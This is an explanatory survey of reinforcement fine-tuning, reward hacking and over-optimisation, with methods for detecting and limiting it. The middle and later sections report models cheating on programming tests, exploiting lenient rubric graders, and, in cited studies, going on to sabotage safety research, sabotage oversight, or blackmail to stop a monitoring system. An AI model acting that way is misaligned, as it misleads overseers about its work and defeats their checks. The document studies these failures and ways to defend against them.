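With eight examples, the full method beat SFT by 6.8 points on aerial images. Ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning accounts for 3.0 of those points and the rule for 3.8. (The paper reports a total of 7.8, but its own averages differ by 6.8.) On medical images the gain was 2.7 points, of which the rule accounts for 2.4. Even the best models were wrong about two thirds of the time or more, so the results show that the method learns faster from few examples, but not that it produces a usable classifier.

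Further tests on UCM separate the parts of the method.

| Addition to ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning | 1 example | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | 23.6% |
| Standard data augmentation | 10.4% | 23.7% |
| Constraint on final answers only | 11.5% | 23.5% |
| Constraint loss | 14.5% | 26.5% |
| Scaled advantages | 15.4% | 27.7% |
| Constraint loss and scaled advantages | 16.1% | 28.8% |

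Data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images, made almost no difference. Constraining only the final answers did little better, perhaps because it misses most of the disagreement between views. For example, a model that gives "harbour" a probability of 95% for one view and 55% for the other has the same most likely answer for both, but its two distributions are far apart.

It is less clear why scaling the advantages works so well. Scaling beat the constraint loss in three of the four settings Cao and colleagues tried, although it doesn't directly make the two distributions more similar. It mainly makes updates smaller on images where the model is inconsistent, which may filter out noisy examples. They report a single result for each setting, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

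Using KL divergence instead of JS divergence for the scaling lowered accuracy with eight examples from 28.8% to 26.5%, probably because KL divergence has no upper limit. In the example with 90% and 10%, KL divergence is 1.76, so the factor 1 − D would be −0.76 and training would discourage correct answers.

### When consistency is not enough

A model that ignores the image and always answers "harbour" satisfies rotation invariance perfectly, because the two distributions are identical and the constraint loss is zero. Only the task reward discourages this solution, and it provides no learning signal when every sampled answer is wrong. If each UCM image started with a 9% chance of a correct answer, 47% of groups of eight answers would contain no correct one. In those groups, the constraint loss would push the model towards consistency without any push towards the right label. Accuracy rose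 in the experiments, so the reward was evidently strong enough to avoid the constant-answer solution.

Another safeguard is to penalise the model for failing to react when it should. In *What to Ignore, What to React*, Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms to place objects on a plate, using PPO and two extra loss terms. One term penalises differences between the robot's action distributions when only the background and irrelevant objects change. The other rewards differences, up to a cap, when the target object moves. They tested the robots with unfamiliar table textures, lighting, object positions and clutter, and averaged the results over three runs.

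| Training | Average success | Success with unfamiliar object positions |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.3% | 56.5% |
| With the invariance term | 58.9% | 67.9% |
| With the sensitivity term | 48.0% | 53.3% |
| With both terms | 62.9% | 69.4% |

The invariance term produced most of the gain. The sensitivity term rewards any change in the action, even a wrong one, which may be why using it alone lowered success with unfamiliar object positions. For the medication orders, a similar pair of terms could require the same order when the chart's facts are rearranged and a different order when the patient's kidney function falls sharply. The second requirement would be wrong for drugs that the kidneys don't clear.

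Enforcing consistency can also preserve a mistake. If the model is right about an image and wrong about its rotated copy, the constraint loss penalises the difference whichever answer is correct. Scaling the advantages affects negative advantages too, so training penalises consistent wrong answers more than inconsistent ones. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 keeps the full −1 if the two distributions agree, but gets only −0.47 if their JS divergence is 0.53. The scaling could help to correct a model that makes the same mistake in every orientation, but it also weakens the correction on images where rotation confuses the model.

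*Consistency as Inductive Bias* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) avoids rewarding shared mistakes by putting the rule in the reward. Half of each GRPO group answers the original image and half the rotated one, and the program pairs the answers. A correct answer gets 1, plus 0.5 if its partner is also correct and the two agree. Suppose both answers in one pair are correct, but in the other pair only the answer for the original image is. The rewards are 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 0, which give advantages of +0.82, +0.82, 0 and −1.63, so the correct answer whose partner was wrong gets no reinforcement.

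They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model, mainly on geometry problems, and averaged its scores on mathematical, general and hallucination benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.9 |
| Consistency reward only | 55.2 |
| Paired views, no bonus | 55.4 |
| Paired views, bonus of 0.5 | 57.5 |

The 2.5-point gain from a bonus of 0.5 is probably a slight overestimate, because that bonus was the best of six values tried on these same benchmarks. The other five values still gained between 1.0 and 1.5 points. The score for the consistency reward alone is less reliable, because its hallucination results match those of the best method to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

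Zou and colleagues also measured consistency directly on 754 pairs of original and rotated geometry problems, using 3-billion-parameter models. Rotation left the outcome unchanged on 82.1% of pairs before training, 84.1% after GRPO and 87.5% with the paired bonus. Rewarding correct answers alone made the model only slightly more consistent. However, the paired bonus gives no signal until the model answers both views correctly, which is a usual weakness of rewards.

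No version of the method can correct a false rule. Cao and colleagues used the medical dataset OrganAMNIST, which has separate labels for left and right kidneys, lungs and thigh bones. A mirror image of a left kidney looks like a right kidney. A model that gave an image and its reflection the same label probabilities could be right on average at most half the time for such pairs. If the symmetry transformation was a reflection, the constraint loss trained the model to make errors on these organs. Accuracy on the dataset still rose from 10.8% to 13.3% with the rule, but when accuracy is this low, the average could easily hide confusion between left and right.

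Locating objects needs a different rule from naming them, because rotating an aerial image moves a ship within it, so the model's coordinates should rotate too. Rearranging a patient's chart can also change its meaning, for example by obscuring whether a rash appeared before or after the first dose of penicillin. Zou and colleagues apply the bonus only to transformations known to preserve the answer and use ordinary GRPO for everything else. A hospital would need clinicians to decide which rearrangements preserve the answer.

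### Penalising only the outputs that need correction

An invariance loss acts whenever two distributions differ, and the KL penalty acts whenever the policy leaves the reference model, even if the new outputs are better. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, replace the KL penalty with one meant to act only when the policy writes something degenerate, such as incoherent text. For each question, training does the following:

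1. The policy writes an answer.
2. A frozen copy of the original model, the refiner, receives the question and the answer. Its instructions are to repeat a good answer word for word and make minimal corrections to a bad one.
3. The program scores both versions and discards the refined one unless it scores higher.
4. If the refined version remains, the program adds a small SFT loss that makes it more probable.

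If an order contained an excessive dose, the refiner could correct the dose and copy everything else. The policy would then learn from the corrected order as well as from the low score.

In practice, the penalty applies to any answer the refiner can improve, not only to degenerate text. In one example, the refiner corrected an indexing error in a readable program and raised its score from −0.3 to 1. The method therefore also supplies better examples, which may explain much of its benefit. The correction also affects more than the tokens it changes. After the first changed token, the loss stays high for the rest of the program because every later token depends on the earlier ones.

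Ma and colleagues first compared the refiner with a KL penalty and with no constraint, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with PPO. The reward kept rising with the refiner, levelled off with the KL penalty and eventually collapsed without a constraint. They had raised the learning rate until training with a default KL penalty began to collapse, so the differences could be smaller at an ordinary learning rate.

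They then added the refiner to DAPO, the GRPO variant, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to write code. Average accuracy on four programming benchmarks was 25.2% before training, 29.3% with DAPO and 33.0% with the refiner. The 30.8% gain that the paper highlights is relative to the untrained model; the gain over DAPO is 3.7 points, or about 13%. As the policy improved, the share of answers that the refiner could improve fell below 10%, so the penalty shrank without a preset schedule. The refiner still had to process every answer, and training took 26.3 hours instead of 17.8. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap DAPO would have closed if it had trained for the extra 8.5 hours.

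## How the score rises while quality falls

Every method described so far maximises a proxy reward, a score that stands in for what the designer wants. Researchers use the term reward hacking for raising this score in ways that do not serve the real goal, or that harm it. This happened in several of the experiments. For example, molecule generators wrote long carbon chains, and a model solving mathematics problems split simple additions into extra steps.

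Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea precise. A proxy reward is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the expected reward. Switching from π to π′ then improves the score and worsens the result. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. If the robot earns reward only for the attic and the bedroom, a higher score never means a worse house. If it earns reward only for the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the other two.

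Hacking is much harder to rule out for a language model than for the robot, because the model's policy is a set of probabilities, while the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose an ideal medication order is worth 1 to the hospital, an adequate one 0.9 and a dangerous one 0, and a grader scores them 1, 0.5 and 0. The grader ranks every pair of orders correctly. But a policy that writes only adequate orders has an average true value of 0.9 and an average score of 0.5, while one that writes 70% ideal and 30% dangerous orders averages 0.7 on both. Training on the score could therefore replace safe orders with a mixture that includes dangerous ones.

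Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. When every possible policy is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. However, a proxy counts as hackable if any switch between policies would raise the proxy and lower the true reward, even though training may never make that switch. Skalse and colleagues cite an earlier study that built proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

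### Three sources of mismatch

A proxy for a set of domain rules can differ from the real goal in three ways:

- **The verifier misjudges the rule.** A grader credits an order for citing a guideline that mentions the drug but doesn't support its use.
- **The rules omit something that matters.** The first checker for medication orders ignored the patient's allergies.
- **The rule is wrong.** The dose table lists an outdated maximum.

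A more accurate verifier corrects only mistakes in applying the rules. It will still miss an allergy that no rule mentions, and it will enforce an outdated limit more reliably.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) deliberately built an extreme case of a wrong rule by altering the tests for 103 programming problems to expect incorrect answers. An honest solution fails these tests, so a model can pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests run or copying the expected answers into the code. In the training runs where a 70-billion-parameter Llama model discovered these tricks, it was using them on nearly every problem by the end of training.

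### Over-optimisation curves

Most mismatches are subtler, and the score is a useful guide for a while. Measuring when it stops being useful requires a true reward to compare it with, but human judgements are too expensive to collect throughout training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and tracked the gold score while optimising a policy against the proxies.

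The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising. The gold score's path depended on d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the formula was

R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

and for reinforcement learning it was

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. A larger α means a faster rise, and a larger β means an earlier and steeper decline. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The gain returns to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times for reinforcement learning.

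Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so policies could gain more from them. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model.

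More data helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the true improvement that M comparisons can support at a KL divergence of K. It grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Once the distance K from the reference model exceeds about log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, moving further brings no more true reward and risks over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Over that 500-fold range, √log M rises by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M. A plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. The experiments selected or reweighted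 answers from a fixed model, so the result still needs testing on policies that learn during training.

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the decline. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy score would raise the gold score by half a point on average. The gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would never fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must take another form. For example, a proxy might be badly wrong about unusual outputs, which the policy produces only after a lot of optimisation.

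### Why accepted errors multiply

Quality can also rise and then fall under a pass-or-fail checker, even if the checker's mistakes never change. Moya and colleagues explain this by dividing outputs into correct ones, accepted errors and rejected ones, and assuming that the checker accepts every correct output. Correct outputs and accepted errors both earn 1, so the expected reward is the share of outputs the checker accepts. Training raises that share, but the reward doesn't determine how much of the share is correct.

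What determines the split is how the updates affect each group. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct outputs, accepted errors and rejected outputs. Each gradient is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that group more probable. Let q be the errors' share of accepted outputs. Moya and colleagues prove that, if training follows the exact gradient of the reward, q grows when

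(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

and only then. The second term is never negative. It grows with q because the more often the policy produces accepted errors, the more they contribute to the update. The first term is positive if learning to write correct outputs instead of rejected ones also pushes the model towards accepted errors. For example, a model that learns to cite guidelines may find it easier to cite any guideline than to find the right one. The first term can also be negative, and if it is negative enough, the errors' share shrinks.

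In the simplest case, one prompt has three possible outputs, one of each kind. The model has one adjustable number per output and turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its number. The first term is then −1 and the squared length in the second term is 2, so the condition becomes 2q − 1 > 0. The errors' share therefore grows exactly when errors make up more than half of the accepted outputs.

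The table follows a policy that starts with 10% correct outputs and 30% accepted errors.

| Stage | Correct | Accepted errors | Total accepted | Errors' share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0% | 30.0% | 40.0% | 75% |
| Correctness peaks | 12.5% | 56.8% | 69.3% | 82% |
| Later | 11.9% | 68.5% | 80.4% | 85% |
| Later still | 6.5% | 90.4% | 96.9% | 93% |
| Near the end | 2.7% | 96.9% | 99.6% | 97% |

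At first, correct outputs and accepted errors both gain probability from the rejected outputs. As rejected outputs become rare, the errors take probability mainly from correct outputs. If a policy began with 15% correct outputs and 75% accepted errors, its share of correct outputs would fall from the first update, because only 10% of its outputs would be rejected ones. If the starting shares in the table were reversed, with 30% correct outputs and 10% accepted errors, the errors would peak and then decline instead of the correct outputs.

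This drift comes from the path training takes. Starting from the same model, the best policy under a weak KL penalty would keep the original ratio of correct outputs to accepted errors, because both earn the same reward. About 25% of its outputs would be correct and 75% would be accepted errors, so its share of correct outputs would be more than twice the original.

The threshold of one half applies only to this simple case. In a simulation with a richer policy, Moya and colleagues started with errors making up 10%, 30% or 50% of accepted outputs. Correctness kept improving when the starting share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell throughout when it was 50%.

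In another experiment, a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, was trained to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and wrong earlier ones, so copying the hint earned full reward. The model first learned from examples in which correct answers and copied hints were equally common. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of its answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The task made cheating unusually easy, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence of how often it occurs in practice.

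### What a lenient grader teaches

Real graders' mistakes are harder to see. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured them by having stronger graders re-mark the same answers against the same rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. In each field, they used GPT-4o-mini as the grader for one run and GPT-OSS-120B for another, keeping all other settings the same. The stronger graders were a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, used only for evaluation.

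Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both fields. The panel matched human experts about as well as experts match each other.

To measure exploitation, the team compared the policy's answers every 25 updates. They took the criteria that the training grader newly credited and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected. For example, if the grader newly credits 200 equally weighted criteria and all three panel members reject the same 100, the exploitation rate is 50%.

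| Field and training grader | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Medical, GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical, GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria. The rate among newly credited criteria is much higher, partly because they include many borderline cases. The increase in that rate during training is therefore better evidence of hacking than the rate itself. With GPT-4o-mini, the panel's score for the answers levelled off while the training score kept rising. The panel gave higher scores to policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

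The team had GPT-5.4 describe why the grader was wrong in each of 53,447 cases, then had a smaller model sort the descriptions. The table adds invented examples from the medication orders.

| Grader's mistake | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The rubric asks for a lower dose and a reason, and the order gives only the lower dose |
| Crediting something unstated | 34.6% | The rubric asks for a warning about kidney damage, and the note only requests a kidney test |
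| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The rubric asks for the guideline on childhood pneumonia, and the order cites the one for adults |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both models and barely changed during training. A designer could therefore expect a better grader to make fewer mistakes, but of the same kinds. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones would target the most common kind.

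The medical policies' scores on HealthBench, marked by GPT-4.1, followed a similar pattern.

| Update | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 300 | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

By this measure, the policy trained with the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, peaked at update 200, halfway through training, and then lost about 19% of its improvement. (The paper gives 25%, but its scores imply 19%.) The policy still finished well above the original model. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each combination once, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

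### When the rubric itself is the problem

The panel of three models also compared whole answers from the original model with answers from the policy trained by the stronger grader. When given the medical rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without it, the panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

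| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help to explain this because they mostly rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Criteria of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Rubric writers can easily list facts to include but cannot list every way an answer might mislead. During training, the share of the first kind of criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more false statements.

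Even without a rubric, the judges had instructions that favoured concise, accurate answers. They had to pay special attention to factual correctness, rate conciseness, and mark a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. These are reasonable priorities for medical advice, but different instructions might have produced a smaller preference for the original model. The preference was also smaller on HealthBench prompts, where a majority of judges favoured the original model in 57% of the cases with a clear winner.

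A stronger grader still reduced the damage. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. These drops reflect both criteria the grader misjudged and criteria missing from the rubrics, and the drop that remained with the stronger grader is probably due mostly to the missing criteria.

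### Planting a bias in the grader

A real grader has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added known biases to the reward. One grader marked each answer against the rubric. Another checked for one irrelevant feature (a specific word, a blessing, praise for the answer itself or a particular layout) and added a bonus of 0.5 if it was present. They recorded the two scores separately, so they could see when the total began to rise mainly because of the bonus.

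Qwen3-4B was trained with each of the four biases on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical advice. Six of the eight runs led to hacking. In the other two, the policy never learned to exploit the bias (blessings on VerInstruct and layout on HealthBench), perhaps because it rarely produced those features to begin with.

The table shows when hacking began in the other six runs and how the trained models scored on a benchmark for the same skill. The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 updates. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers.

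| Dataset and rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Hacking began at update | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, specific word | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, layout | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench, blessing | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench, specific word | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

Within each dataset, the policy found a bias sooner if the feature it favored already tended to appear in good answers. This fits the first term in the growth condition for accepted errors, because updates that reinforce good answers also reinforce the feature. The pattern is only tentative because each dataset had three runs.

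Most shortcuts spread quickly once the model found them. Layout was the exception, taking about 140 updates to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, whatever the size of the bonus. The original model also produced the layout only 66% of the time when asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A shortcut therefore spreads more slowly if the model has trouble producing it.

Without an added bias, training raised the benchmark score from 31.7 to 33.3 for instructions and from 42.8 to 47.4 for medical advice. On VerInstruct, all three biases left the model worse than before training. On HealthBench, the biases toward blessings and specific words reduced the improvement, while the bias toward self-praise brought the score well below the starting point. In both datasets, the bias that the policy found last did the most harm, so a long period of apparently healthy training is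 weak evidence that the policy won't exploit a bias later. Wang and colleagues used one small policy and an unusually large, clear-cut bonus, and a real grader's biases may take longer to exploit.

### From hacking to other misbehaviour

Learning to cheat on one task can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. As Jose and Stastny recount, MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that models that learned to exploit flawed programming tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with their altered tests, giving the model hints about the available tricks. They then measured its behaviour in unrelated situations, using an automated auditor that looked for several kinds of misconduct and two role-played scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking the law.

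Misconduct rose as the model learned to cheat. It stayed low in runs where the model never discovered the tricks and in runs where the researchers fixed the tests so that cheating no longer worked. It also stayed low when the prompts described cheating as acceptable for the task, even though the model still cheated. One explanation is that training a model to do something it treats as forbidden makes it more willing to do other forbidden things, and that permission prevents this. Another replication, which Jose and Stastny cite, found no measurable benefit from such prompts.

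Teaching the model beforehand that reward hacking is acceptable did not reduce its later misconduct. Jose and Stastny trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke more favourably of hacking and defended this view when challenged. After it learned to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misconduct across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents.

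The effect also varies between models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined versions of OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o that had learned reward hacking. Both scored 0% on the main measure of misalignment, but the o3-mini version sabotaged oversight more often than before it learned to hack rewards. All these experiments involved blatant cheating on programming tasks, so it is unclear whether a model that learns to pad its answers for a lenient grader would change the same way.

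## Detecting and limiting over-optimisation

To check for over-optimisation, a developer needs some source of information about correctness beyond the training logs, which hold every prompt, output and score. Moya and colleagues prove that without one, no analysis of the logs can reliably reveal accepted errors, and no adjustment based on the logs can guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers.

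### Why the training record is not enough

The proof compares two definitions of correctness that the checker cannot tell apart. Suppose a checker accepts any medication order that cites a real pneumonia guideline. Some accepted orders cite the guideline for adults and others the guideline for children. Under definition A, only the adult guideline is right for these patients. Under definition B, only the children's guideline is right. Now imagine training twice from the same starting model with the same random draws, once in a world where A is true and once where B is true:

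1. The two models are identical, so they write the same order.
2. The checker gives both orders the same score, because it doesn't use either definition.
3. Both models receive the same update, so they are still identical when the next step begins.

Both runs produce the same outputs, scores, gradients and parameters, however long training lasts. A monitor that sees only this record must therefore give the same result for both. If it labels the orders with the adult guideline as correct, it is right under A but wrong under B. Guessing at random doesn't help, because the chance of error is still at least one half under one of the definitions. The record can't even show whether any accepted orders are wrong, because it would be the same under A and under a third definition that makes every accepted order correct.

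The argument also applies to attempted fixes. Under A, training should make orders with the children's guideline rarer and keep the rest. Under B, the same update would remove correct orders and keep the errors. Moya and colleagues illustrate this by simulating a penalty on the size of the reward gradient, which other researchers have proposed as a safeguard. Tuning the penalty only changed which definition benefited. Without the penalty, every update reduced errors and preserved correct outputs under one definition, and none did under the other. With the strongest penalty, no update did so under the first definition and fewer than a quarter did under the second.

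The proof assumes a fixed checker that accepts every correct output. If the checker could reject some correct outputs, even more definitions would fit the record. The result concerns guarantees that must hold for every such definition, so a monitor with other knowledge can still succeed on a particular task. For example, a pharmacist who sees that the patients are children can rule out definition A. Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that searches training logs for the point where hacking began. Such an agent can also use prior knowledge of good answers.

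### Correcting from audited samples

Moya and colleagues add the missing information by auditing some of the accepted outputs, which means finding out whether they are really correct. Each training step then works as follows:

1. The policy samples a batch, the checker scores it, and GRPO computes its usual update.
2. An auditor labels a random share of the accepted outputs as correct or incorrect.
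3. From the errors found, the program estimates which change to the parameters would make accepted errors more probable. If the auditor examined a quarter of the accepted outputs, each error counts four times to make up for those the audit missed.
4. The program removes any part of this change that would also alter the acceptance rate.
5. It subtracts the rest from the GRPO update.

Step 4 protects the correct outputs. The acceptance rate is the share of correct outputs plus the share of accepted errors, so a correction that lowers the share of accepted errors without changing the acceptance rate must raise the share of correct outputs by the same amount. This guarantee holds only while the correction is stronger than the reward's push towards errors and the audits cover the errors the policy makes, or errors similar enough that suppressing some suppresses the others.

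The team tested the method on the digit-replacement task, in which a policy could earn full reward by copying a wrong hint. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Training | Correct | Accepted errors | Audits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 30.5% | 39.1% | – |
| GRPO | 2.2% | 97.2% | 0 |
| GRPO, all accepted outputs audited | 97.2% | 1.7% | 293 |
| GRPO, a quarter of accepted outputs audited | 95.2% | 4.4% | 72 |

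When the auditor labels every accepted output, the labels amount to a perfect checker, so the last row is more informative. Doing only a quarter of the audits preserved about 97% of the improvement. Step 4 helped only with speed. With full auditing, correctness after five of the 20 rounds was 85.0% with Step 4 and 65.6% without it, but the final results were slightly better without it.

Each run audited 72 of its 320 sampled outputs, or 22.5%. At that rate, a run that samples a million medication orders would need 225,000 audits. A smaller share might be enough in a longer run, but the experiment didn't test this. The audit labels were also free of errors because they came from a program that had the right answers, whereas clinicians would sometimes disagree.

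### Limiting how far the policy moves

Several common safeguards keep the policy close to its starting point without adding any information about correctness. They therefore limit both the harm and the benefit of training.

Moya and colleagues show that if training starts at the reference model and follows the exact gradient, a KL penalty with weight β keeps the KL divergence from exceeding (1 − p₀)/β, where p₀ is the share of outputs the checker accepts at the start. The probability of accepted errors can then change by at most √(KL/2). Suppose the checker initially accepts 40% of orders, and the hospital wants a guarantee that accepted errors will rise by no more than 10 percentage points. The divergence must then be at most 0.02, which requires a β of at least 30. At that value, the best policy raises the acceptance rate only from 40% to 40.8%. At β = 0.1, the formula allows a change of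 more than 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. The penalty may work better in practice than this bound suggests, but if the policy has become more accurate than the reference model, the penalty pulls it back towards the reference model's mistakes.

Stopping early limits the number of updates, but the developer cannot use the training score to decide when to stop. In the four main runs of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, that score peaked at or just before the final checkpoint, even when quality, as scored by the panel of stronger graders, had peaked much earlier. The formulas of Gao and colleagues predict when quality will peak, but fitting them requires true scores. If correctness falls from the first update, stopping at any later point still leaves the model less correct than it was before training.

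*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu et al., 2025) also limits over-optimisation, by bounding the reward. A learned reward model can give an odd output an extremely high score, and a bound limits how much the policy can gain from it. If all rewards lie between 0 and M, the best policy under the exponential formula raises no output's probability by more than a factor of exp(M/β). That factor is still about 22,000 when M = 1 and β = 0.1. Bounding also doesn't help when a pass-or-fail checker accepts wrong outputs, because its rewards are already bounded.

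Laidlaw and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead change the divergence that the penalty uses. The χ² divergence shows why the choice matters. It is the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² over the reference model's outputs, so it penalises a large increase in the probability of a rare output much more heavily than KL divergence does. To see what it guarantees, scale the proxy and true rewards so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference model, and let ρ be their correlation there. The true reward then splits into ρ times the proxy reward and an uncorrelated remainder. Moving the policy can lower the average remainder by at most √((1 − ρ²) · χ²), so

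true reward ≥ ρ · proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)

Suppose ρ is 0.9 and training raises the proxy reward to 1. If χ² is 2, the true reward must be at least 0.28, so the policy has improved. If χ² is 9, the lower limit is −0.41, so the policy might be worse than before. Calculating this lower limit is more useful than only limiting how far the policy moves, but it requires knowing ρ. Since ρ can't be calculated from the training record, someone has to judge a sample of the reference model's outputs independently.

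### Better graders and repaired rubrics

A stronger grader adds information at every update, and it greatly reduced exploitation in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A held-out judge marks the policy's answers but never supplies the reward. It requires less grading because it marks only occasional checkpoints, but it can reveal over-optimisation only if its mistakes differ from those of the training grader.

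Human audits can test whether the graders are reliable. Medical experts had labelled about 3,200 pairs of an answer and a criterion as pass or fail, and the researchers scored each grader against these labels by its average F1 for passes and fails. The three panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, the stronger training grader 80.2 and the weaker one 76.3. The panel members therefore matched the experts about as closely as the stronger grader they were supposed to check. Combining three models from different companies is still an advantage, but the panel can't expose a mistake that all three share with the training grader.

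Better grading doesn't help when the rubric leaves something out. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for such gaps before training begins, using language models in several roles:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion but contains a serious defect.
2. The grader marks the answer against the rubric. If it gets full marks, a separate quality judge confirms that the defect is real and serious.
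3. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The grader marks the answer again. The revision stands if the answer now loses marks and a reviewer approves the new criteria.

The rubric is revised for up to seven rounds, stopping early if three rounds pass without an accepted revision. In one of the paper's examples, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and the original rubric misses the error because it checks only the name. For a medication order, an attacker could write an answer that prescribes amoxicillin to a patient with a penicillin allergy, and the repair would add a criterion about allergies.

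On pairs of answers where the better one was already known, the repaired rubrics picked it 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing an answer, so most of the gain depended on concrete examples. The number of criteria per rubric rose only from 4.4 to 4.7 on one set of tests.

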